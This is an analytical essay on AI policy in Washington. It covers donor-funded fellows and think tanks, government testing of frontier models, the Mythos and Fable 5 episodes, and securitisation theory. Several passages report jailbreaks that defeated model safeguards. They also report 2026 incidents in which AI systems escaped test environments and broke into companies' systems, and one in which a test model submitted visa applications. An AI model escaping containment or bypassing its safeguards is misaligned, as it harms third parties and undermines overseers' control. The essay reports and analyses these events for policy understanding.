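The Horizon Institute for Public Service, another Open Philanthropy grantee, recruits people who understand AI or biotechnology, places them in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, and pays their salaries. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in such posts. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) relays Politico's finding that Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators Chuck Schumer relied on to lead his work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Richard Blumenthal also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security.

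A senator's office has good reason to accept a fellow, because few congressional staff have a technical background and the fellow costs the office nothing. The funder benefits because a fellow can draft an amendment or prepare the senator for a hearing, while someone giving a briefing can only ask for these things to be done. The fellow also stays for months, long enough to learn how the office works and whom its staff trust.

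Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. This is impressive, but people who apply usually want a policy career anyway. Retention also doesn't show what the fellows changed. Rounds, for example, later introduced the bill for an AGI steering committee at the Pentagon. The subject would interest Horizon's funders, but there is no public evidence that a fellow was involved.

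### From security posts to AI companies

People also move from government to AI companies. Paul Nakasone, a general who ran the National Security Agency until February 2024, joined OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee that June. In August 2025 Anthropic set up a council of national security advisers. Its members included Roy Blunt and Jon Tester, both former senators; Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defence secretary; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; and Richard Fontaine, the head of the think tank CNAS. Tarun Chhabra worked at CSET, another think tank, then on technology at Biden's National Security Council, before becoming Anthropic's head of national security policy.

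Former officials can tell a company which office handles a particular danger and how to describe a technical problem so that an agency will recognise it as part of its job. Serving officials are also more likely to return a former colleague's calls. But former officials also help companies win government contracts. In July 2025, a month before Anthropic announced its council, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. An official may find it hard to tell whether a former colleague is giving a warning or a sales pitch, as happened in Congress with the demonstration of Mythos.

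The armed forces have recruited from the industry too. In June 2025 four technology executives, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer, became part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve.

Well-connected advisers offer limited protection when the politics change. Anthropic had serious disputes with the Trump administration in 2026 despite its council, and its hiring even became a grievance. In March, David Sacks responded to a claim that Biden's officials had tried to take control of AI. He wrote that their AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as they left government, and MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported his comment with approval. Sacks's claim was true of Chhabra and of Elizabeth Kelly, who had directed the government's AI Safety Institute.

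### The case against the donors

In 2023, Politico described a network that wanted Washington to focus on the long-term risks of AI. The network's critics feared that this would distract Congress from immediate rules that would bind AI companies. Several people Politico interviewed also saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, an independent watchdog, similarly thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funders had an interest.

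Sacks argued nearly the opposite, that the network wanted too much regulation. In October 2025, as the White House's AI czar, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry gets rules written for its own benefit. In Sacks's view, a company that must ask Washington's permission to release a model needs lawyers and lobbyists, which large companies can afford and new ones can't. The following month he blamed distrust of AI on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, Fortune). The grants to CSET and RAND described above total about $116 million, but they are only part of the network's spending, so they neither confirm nor refute his figure.

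The charge that donors wanted to make money is the weaker part of this. Moskovitz began funding CSET before Anthropic existed. Two years later, at about the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House, he invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which was worth $124 million. In 2025 he transferred his stake, then worth roughly $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. Sacks himself said in March 2026 that Anthropic might be acting from ideology rather than to keep out competitors, but that the effect would be the same (MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

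Cruz's letter of September 2024 contains better evidence of influence. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee six weeks earlier. Politico had reported that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section on the safety of powerful models. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. A few days before Biden signed the order, Matheny told his staff that RAND's analyses had informed it and new export controls. RAND clearly contributed to the text, though these accounts differ on how much.

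The letter is less reliable on other points. Cruz treats the order as part of a plan to censor Americans. He also describes Matheny as a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with his work at RAND.

A more serious objection is that one donor can make a single opinion look like several. An official might read a CSET study, take part in a RAND exercise and ask a Horizon fellow for advice, then treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Open Philanthropy has funded all three. The official should know that the sources share a funder, although this doesn't make the advice wrong, and people at these organisations disagree.

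Foundations also shaped research in the 1980s. Soskis quotes a Brookings report saying that MacArthur's purposes had become "integral to our research planning". The 1991 case still seems less troubling, because Carter made his argument to senators as an outsider and the foundation involved had nothing to sell. Open Philanthropy gave CSET about $32 million a year. For comparison, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

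### The attacks of September 2026

The criticism became much harsher after Dario Amodei's appeal for a slowdown. Many of the officials who spoke out criticized effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The movement has influenced Open Philanthropy and many AI safety researchers. Forlini (2026) reports in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to force the military into submission, and Emil Michael, who runs the Pentagon's research and engineering, called its ideology dangerous.

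Around the same time, an outside political adviser to Trump wrote a memo that circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a copy for *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. The adviser claimed that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families", a reference to its members' interest in animal welfare. He listed Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the network. The movement's views on animal welfare have no bearing on whether AI systems are dangerous. The memo may still matter to anyone hoping to place a fellow in a federal agency, since a grant once seen as a mark of quality could now count against an applicant.

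### How the organisations reply

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. Horizon says that it takes no stand on policy and that its donors don't direct what fellows do. RAND likewise says that donors don't direct its findings. These replies address whether donors give orders, but few serious critics allege that they do. Donors who choose which experts to support have little need to give them orders. The Washington Examiner acknowledges that donors often fund people who already agree with them, but says some critics think this still gives the rich more say over policy.

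Anthropic has disputed Sacks's description and kept its distance from effective altruism. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder, who found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Daniela Amodei has said that she doesn't identify with the term effective altruism. The movement has no formal membership, but people at Anthropic have close personal ties to it. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

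Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He conceded that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misunderstand, and that the movement could explain them better.

### What the records leave out

Open Philanthropy publishes who received its grants, how much they received and often what the money was for. Freedom of information requests produced the paperwork on Buchanan's appointment. But American charities don't have to publish their donors' names, and those that choose to, like RAND, may leave out the amounts. Congress is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, so a memo that a fellow writes for a senator normally stays private. RAND's drafts for the 2023 order are not public either.

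Researchers could learn a good deal without those documents. Horizon presumably has more offices asking for fellows than it can supply. Researchers could compare the bills, hearing questions and letters of offices that got a fellow with those of offices that asked but did not get one, which would give a rough idea of what a fellow changes. Organisers could also publish each proposal on the day they send it to officials, so that anyone could compare it with the later law. The participants in Nunn–Lugar wrote freely about how they had brought the policy about, but by then it had worked and had support in both parties. The people who worked on Biden's AI order have little reason to publicise a donor's help now.

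## Government testing of AI models and the effect of incidents

Officials who get a warning from a campaigner or think tank have to decide whether to trust the source. Government staff can also test the technology themselves, and sometimes an accident or attack shows officials what it can do before anyone arranges a test. In 2023 Britain and the United States each set up a body to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

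### How a government tests a model

No national law in Britain or the United States requires a company to hand over an unreleased model, so testing starts with a voluntary agreement. The company lets government testers use the model over a private connection, usually for days or weeks before release, and keeps the weights. It may also supply a version without some of the safeguards. Testers want both versions because a model whose safeguards block instructions for growing a pathogen may still be able to produce them.

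The testers ask the model questions written by biologists and chemists, let it try to break into a practice network, and look for ways around its refusals. In November 2024 the British and American bodies published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American body found that publicly known tricks defeated the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when ministers renamed it and told it to concentrate on crime and national security. It works with the defence ministry's laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so a worrying result can reach the intelligence services quickly. In December 2025 the institute reported that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the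 time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Officials can track such figures from year to year, which they can't do with a briefing.

The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under an earlier name. That November the government formed a task force to connect the testers with the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department's laboratories and other agencies. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff now report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. The President's aides may therefore hear of a finding sooner, but companies and Congress have more reason to wonder whether politics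 affected it.

Nuclear risks are harder to test for because much of what a model must not reveal is secret. Anthropic's staff could not judge which answers were dangerous, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that maintains American nuclear weapons, could not simply tell them. From April 2024, the agency's specialists questioned Claude models in a Top Secret setting. They later gave Anthropic a list of warning signs that its staff were allowed to see, which Anthropic used to build a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks conversations for attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon.

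Anthropic reported in August 2025 that, in a test on a few hundred invented conversations, the classifier caught about 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. In real use, it flagged some harmless discussion of events in the Middle East. Outsiders can't check whether it uses the right warning signs. But the agency's specialists learned what the model could do by asking their own questions, so they did not have to rely on the company's account.

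### Eligible Receiver

The Pentagon had seen in 1997 how persuasive a live test could be. Willis Ware had warned about shared computers thirty years earlier, but many senior officers still left computer security to technicians. Kenneth Minihan, the general who ran the NSA, wanted to show them the danger by attacking their networks. That June the Joint Chiefs of Staff let his hackers try, in an exercise called Eligible Receiver.

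A few dozen NSA staff played the agents of a hostile state, using only equipment and software that anybody could buy or download. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, that the organisers had set aside two weeks but the hackers needed only four days. They got into the networks of Pacific Command and the Pentagon's command centre, where they read and forged messages, and hardly anyone noticed. Umpires only assumed that attacks on the power grid and the emergency telephone system would succeed, so the exercise was much better evidence about military computers than about civilian ones.

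Eligible Receiver convinced senior officers that the weakness was real, because their own colleagues had exploited it on their machines. Yet the Pentagon did not set up a joint task force to defend its networks until December 1998, after real intruders had broken in that February. The United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq at the time, and officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two Californian teenagers and an Israeli. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, who later originated Dark Winter, asked a roomful of officials who was in charge of the response, and nobody was. The exercise had prepared officials to take the break-in seriously, and the break-in probably made defending the networks urgent.

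### The response to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and limited access to selected organisations. The Trump administration's work on AI security sped up after that, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies on a new approach, which included an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June.

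The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) made the director of the NSA responsible for deciding which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers could volunteer a covered model for government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could help officials choose those partners. Many press accounts described this as 30 days before public release, which may come later. The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. The voluntary scheme could not serve as authority for compulsory licensing.

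Anthropic's warning contributed to a new organisation and a changed decision within two months. Officials could give the model real software and see what it found, so they did not have to imagine the danger. The response also required little compromise from the administration, which opposed regulation, because companies could choose whether to take part in the scheme.

### The June export restrictions

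Ten days after the order was issued, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while only a few trusted partners received Mythos 5. The US government and Britain's institute had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a flaw.

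On 12 June, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off the models for everyone.

Accounts of the reason for the order differ. In his letter to the company, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks said that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks also denied what others suspected, that the order was connected to the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable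 5* (2026) calls the order a misunderstanding and says the company had received only spoken evidence of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

The two sides also disagree about the hours before the order. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), one official said the administration had spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat. According to Politico's reconstruction, relayed by the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Amodei asked for more time and information during three calls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were unmoved because they regarded an NSA review of Amazon's findings as "proof".

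Lutnick's stated reason may reflect the legal power he used more than what prompted him. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked whether he had relied on a rule about exports for military intelligence, which requires a finding of the kind of risk he cited. Amazon's report more likely prompted the order, since officials and Anthropic both link the two.

The published evidence favours Anthropic on whether the flaw justified the order, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic. The company reported that every other model it tried, including small and older ones, could write the same exploit. It also reported that CAISI's researchers considered Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong. The NSA's review is not public, so nobody outside government can tell whether it found something that Anthropic missed.

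The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time but also refused more harmless requests. Anthropic had also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to report serious bypasses quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). A few senior officials had acted within a day on a private company's report, even though the government had helped test the same safeguards weeks earlier.

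### The July incident and the August talks

In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during tests of their hacking skills. Most earlier warnings about loss of control had been based on hypothetical scenarios, but now two leading developers had reported actual incidents that came close to it.

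Politicians reacted at once. A House panel on cybersecurity asked Sam Altman for a briefing, and 15 Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, according to *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Altman visited the White House, and officials were due to meet the main AI companies there on 4 August to discuss government testing.

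Officials would probably have met the companies when they did in August even without the break-ins, because the June order had given them 60 days to design the voluntary scheme. That deadline fell on 1 August, and the White House said on 3 August that the work was complete.

The White House did not publish the scheme, and much of it was classified. According to *White House to meet with top AI companies*, a CNN report (Gold, 2026), even the companies' staff did not know which agency would lead the reviews or whether the scheme covered models that anybody can download. OpenAI wanted CAISI to have a central role in the testing. Bessent had proposed an independent regulator in which companies would have a large say, and a plan of that kind collapsed in September.

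Lawmakers have attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc" (Tucker, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Defense One, 2026). Five Democratic senators complained of "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked for a law to make testing permanent (Reuters, *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers*, 2026). There is a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, since publishing a list of them could help attackers and let companies train their models to pass. It is much harder to see why the public should not know who runs the reviews and what happens to a model that does badly.

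### The September accord and the task force

On 29 September, about two weeks after dismissing Amodei's appeal for a slowdown, Trump signed two executive orders. One concerned the government website. The other replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The safety commitments were in a separate one-page accord with Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

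The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. Each would also have an internal team check those controls, an outside firm audit them and its board review them, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it apparently has no legal force. Amazon, whose researchers had led to the June restrictions, did not sign.

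On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and he has cited as an example how financial regulators worked out risk models with banks. His vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

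The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. It also ordered a separate risk report from the President's council of science advisers, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, first reported for Semafor. The council will examine three areas:

- cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;
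- biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses;
- "model control and accountability", which seems to come closest to what campaigners mean by loss of control.

Sacks, the council's co-chair, is also an outside participant in the task force. He has long quarreled with Anthropic, so readers will want to see whose evidence the report uses.

Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government of hacks, bypassed safeguards and other problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders telling companies that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

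The threat is hard to reconcile with the charter, which leaves industry as the main manager of risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. It may propose some later, since the charter reportedly includes the question of whether companies should be legally required to report breaches. Kupor told CNBC that the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to vouch for their own work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the task force has no authority from Congress. The task force is temporary, though the White House may extend it or pass its work to an agency.

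Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a bill that would set a firmer rule for the Pentagon's suppliers. Companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million would have to report the theft of a model's weights within 72 hours, and worrying behaviour by a model within seven days of judging it serious (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The bill would not change Anthropic's position, because the Pentagon has stopped buying from it.

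### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute began over Anthropic's refusal to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Michael helped lead the talks for the Pentagon, which saw these limits as infringing on the military's authority. The talks broke down in early 2026, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it had never given an American company. In May it made agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use their AI on classified networks.

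Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal court in California found that a designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

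A commander has reason to worry about a supplier that can refuse certain uses, but this has little to do with whether the company is right about AI's dangers. Officials did not keep the two questions separate. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that, after the June restrictions, Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wrote that some things mattered more than "revenue cycles, clickbait, and pre-IPO valuation". Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and anyone who accepted Davies's view could dismiss the company's next warning as marketing.

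Anthropic kept some of its standing in the government. The White House worked with it on the June order while the Pentagon was fighting it in court. In September Lutnick said the company had "gotten religion" and repaired its relations with the government, though the Pentagon replied that the blacklisting remained. NDTV Profit reports that three days after Amodei's essay, Michael and Lutnick discussed AI risks with Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive who had negotiated the end of the restrictions. A defence official said the department's position on the company had not changed.

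The departments that Anthropic co-operated with treated it much better than the department it had refused. Officials may therefore judge a warning partly by whether its source is helpful in other ways. If so, a company that wants officials to believe its warnings about catastrophe has a reason to accept military uses it objects to, which is awkward for anyone who relies on its judgement.

### Incidents and arguments compared

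In 2026 officials seemed to respond more to events and demonstrations than to arguments. Mythos led to an executive order within two months, and Amazon's report led to export restrictions within days. By the end of November, the July open letter had produced no agreement to pace AI research.

But the measures in question were very different. After Mythos, officials could test models and repair software without giving up any of the American lead in AI. The July letter and Amodei's essay concerned slowing research, which could have reduced that lead. A fair comparison would need an argument and an incident that both gave officials reason to take the same measure.

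The arguments and the incidents were not independent either. Officials learned what Mythos could do largely from Anthropic, and Amodei used the July break-in as evidence in his September essay. The public knows about the break-ins mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them, and a company less worried about AI risk might not have done so. Better models also made both break-ins more likely and warnings more believable. By the autumn, officials had the November elections to think about too.

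The type of danger may matter more than whether officials learn about it through an argument or an event. Mythos and the Amazon report both concerned people using AI to hack, and the government already had agencies, laws and budgets to deal with hacking. In the July incident, the AI system acted on its own, and the quickest responses were requests for briefings and documents. The incident's most plausible effect on policy came three months later, in the task force's plan for early warnings and attention to "model control".

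Dated drafts would help to show whether the July incident led officials to plan a reporting system. If they were already planning one in June, the incident had little to do with it. Researchers could also compare how each department treated OpenAI and Anthropic after the two companies disclosed similar break-ins within weeks of each other. If the Pentagon was much harsher towards Anthropic, its opinion of the company would explain its response better than the incidents do.

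## How a warning changes when security institutions adopt it

By August 2026 the NSA was testing Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model, on American military networks. It was also using the model to look for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which relays reporting by The New York Times. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos to "unilateral disarmament". The agency evidently believed Anthropic's warning about Mythos and took the danger as a reason to use the model.

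### Securitisation theory

In most countries road accidents kill far more people than terrorists do, yet governments handle road safety through ordinary law and terrorism through secret services and emergency powers. In the 1990s Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues in Copenhagen tried to explain how an issue comes to be treated as an emergency, a process they called securitisation.

Securitisation starts with a speaker, usually a political leader, who says that something threatens the survival of an object people value, most often the state. The speaker asks for exceptional measures, such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. If the audience accepts the claim, the normal rules of politics no longer fully apply. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has made only what Buzan and Wæver call a securitising move.

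McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, explains that Wæver at first thought calling something a security issue was enough to make it one, much as saying "I promise" makes a promise. The fuller version of the theory, which he published with Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in 1998, gave the audience more importance. The speaker's authority also matters, as does whether the threat resembles one that people already fear.

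Dario Amodei's essay of September 2026 was a failed attempt at securitisation because President Trump, whose agreement mattered most, rejected it. The export restrictions in June were a successful securitisation because the few officials with the power to act accepted that two of Anthropic's models endangered the country.

Securitization theory leaves open whether a threat is real. Wæver generally preferred to move issues back into ordinary politics, where opponents can bargain and ask questions. Campaigners who want governments to treat AI as an emergency may therefore end up with less say in the process.

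McDonald objects that the theory focuses on leaders' speeches, so it misses threats that build up through images and routine office work. He also thinks it doesn't adequately explain why some claims convince people and others don't. The NSA's use of Mythos supports his first point, because it grew out of technical tests and no leader had to declare the model a weapon.

### Threats to all humanity

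In *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) extended the theory to threats larger than any one state. States easily come to see each other as threats, but a speaker who warns that the whole world is in danger has trouble finding an audience.

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, wrote his dissertation on this subject. Its abstract, reproduced in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, describes two competing accounts of a dangerous technology. In one, the technology threatens humanity, so states should restrain themselves together. In the other, a rival may get it first, so the nation has to stay ahead. Sears argued that the great powers decide which account prevails, because no world government can act for humanity. Three things influence their choice: how stable the balance of power is, what powerful groups at home want, and what leaders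 believe about the threat.

Sears's first case was the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to run dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy the bombs first. Each government seems to have feared what the other might do in the meantime more than it feared the bomb, and the talks failed. Sears also studied the Biological Weapons Convention and the debate about AI since 2014.

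In his tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, questions how Sears sorted his cases. Sears counted biological weapons among the issues on which the great powers had agreed to act, but the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention and built the largest biological weapons programme in history. This shows that a treaty may leave people in as much danger as before. Belfield also suggests the limits on missile defences as a good example of great-power agreement. This objection is harder for Sears to answer, because the superpowers agreed to those limits in 1972, in the middle of the Cold War, when each was thinking about its own security.

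Other scholars disagree about why threats to humanity get so little response. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) considers the existing explanations ad hoc and looks instead at how people think about time, since anyone who says humanity may end is asking them to treat its future as finite. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) stays closer to Sears and argues that the strategic cultures of rival powers helped justify nuclear deterrence and obscured the alternatives.

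Treating a technology as a national threat may also lead to measures that protect everybody. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states gave up biological weapons for national security reasons before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. Similarly, an American rule that made AI companies guard their models' weights against Chinese spies would also keep the weights from terrorists. This argument works well for theft and misuse but doesn't help much with the pace of AI research, where a government that fears its rival has a reason to speed up. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells accept this, and expect the outcome to depend on whether states fear AI more than they fear their rivals.

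Sears's preferred account would have drawbacks even if it prevailed. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) ask who would get to speak for humanity, and worry that a small elite could claim exceptional powers in its name. Their example is a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which discusses worldwide surveillance as a defence against destructive technologies.

### Which dangers security institutions take up

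Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analysed 25 texts about AI by American government bodies, scientists and news outlets, and counted how often certain themes came up. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, regulation made up about 20 per cent of the coded passages and military themes less than 2 per cent. In a report by the National Security Commission on AI, regulation made up about 3 per cent and military themes almost 11 per cent. That report also mentioned China 696 times. Most of the scientists' statements described a danger to humanity as a whole.

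The sample is small, and a commission on national security was always likely to write about rivals. But this is how selection works, because Congress gives a body a subject and the body looks for the parts of AI that fall under it. PRIO's *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* describes something similar in Britain, where some officials called the launch of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment" and policymakers then scrambled to fit AI into existing cybersecurity frameworks. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that the American threat assessment of March 2026 described China as the most capable competitor in AI and said that China aims to overtake the United States by 2030.

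This preference has practical reasons. An agency can ask for money to keep up with a rival and measure its progress against that rival. Loss of control has no foreign culprit, and it might begin in a system the military itself bought. According to Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, Senator Richard Blumenthal said in September 2026 that a runaway AI endangered the Pentagon as much as any other organisation. He also said that the department was good at assessing risks but had so far avoided this responsibility.

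Chorev and Predd (2025) offer a different explanation in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*. They argue that security leaders rarely choose their priorities and instead respond to events, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If they are right, officials may neglect loss of control over AI mainly because it has not yet caused a disaster. The two explanations are hard to separate, because agencies also respond faster to events that fit their existing work.

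Several official documents do name loss of control, so the pattern has exceptions. Biden's order covered models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out powerful cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception, and it required developers to report the results of their safety tests. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that mentioned problems in controlling advanced AI. In 2025 Congress told the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee to study how people could override very advanced systems. By September 2026, concern about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump and Xi's meeting, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

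Officials can recognise the risk of losing control of AI, and Biden's order shows that they will sometimes regulate it. But Trump revoked that order, and the fastest-moving measures since then concern hacking and foreign access to models. The bias seems stronger in officials' actions than in their writing.

### Slowing down as "unilateral disarmament"

On 23 September 2026, hours before Xi was due in the United States, Cameron Stanley, a senior Pentagon technology official, rejected calls to slow AI development. MeriTalk reports that he acknowledged risks but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". He wanted the military to use American companies' lead, and said up to 2 million people a week were using the Pentagon's AI platform. Before its launch, about 80,000 people in the department had used AI. The same month, Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, said AI was a race the United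 States could not lose, according to Népszava, which cites Politico.

Stanley's phrase describes an American halt while China continues, which differs from the best-known proposals. Amodei wanted an eventual understanding with authoritarian governments, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a pause. But Amodei's plan would have limited companies in democratic countries first, and Stanley's objection applies to that stage. The Cipher Brief cites estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind the best American ones, so a long one-sided delay could erase that lead.

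The Pentagon held this view before Trump returned to office. In May 2023 its chief information officer, John Sherman, dismissed the idea of "taking a knee for six months" (Demarest 2023, *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says*). A change of president alone is therefore unlikely to change the department's position.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks the reasoning behind such statements. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it rests on three assumptions: that a lead in AI lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

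He answers the first argument by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty for companies and can encourage investment. In response to the third, he says that without rules he expects more cyberattacks and AI-generated disinformation in the near term, then easier access to biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control.

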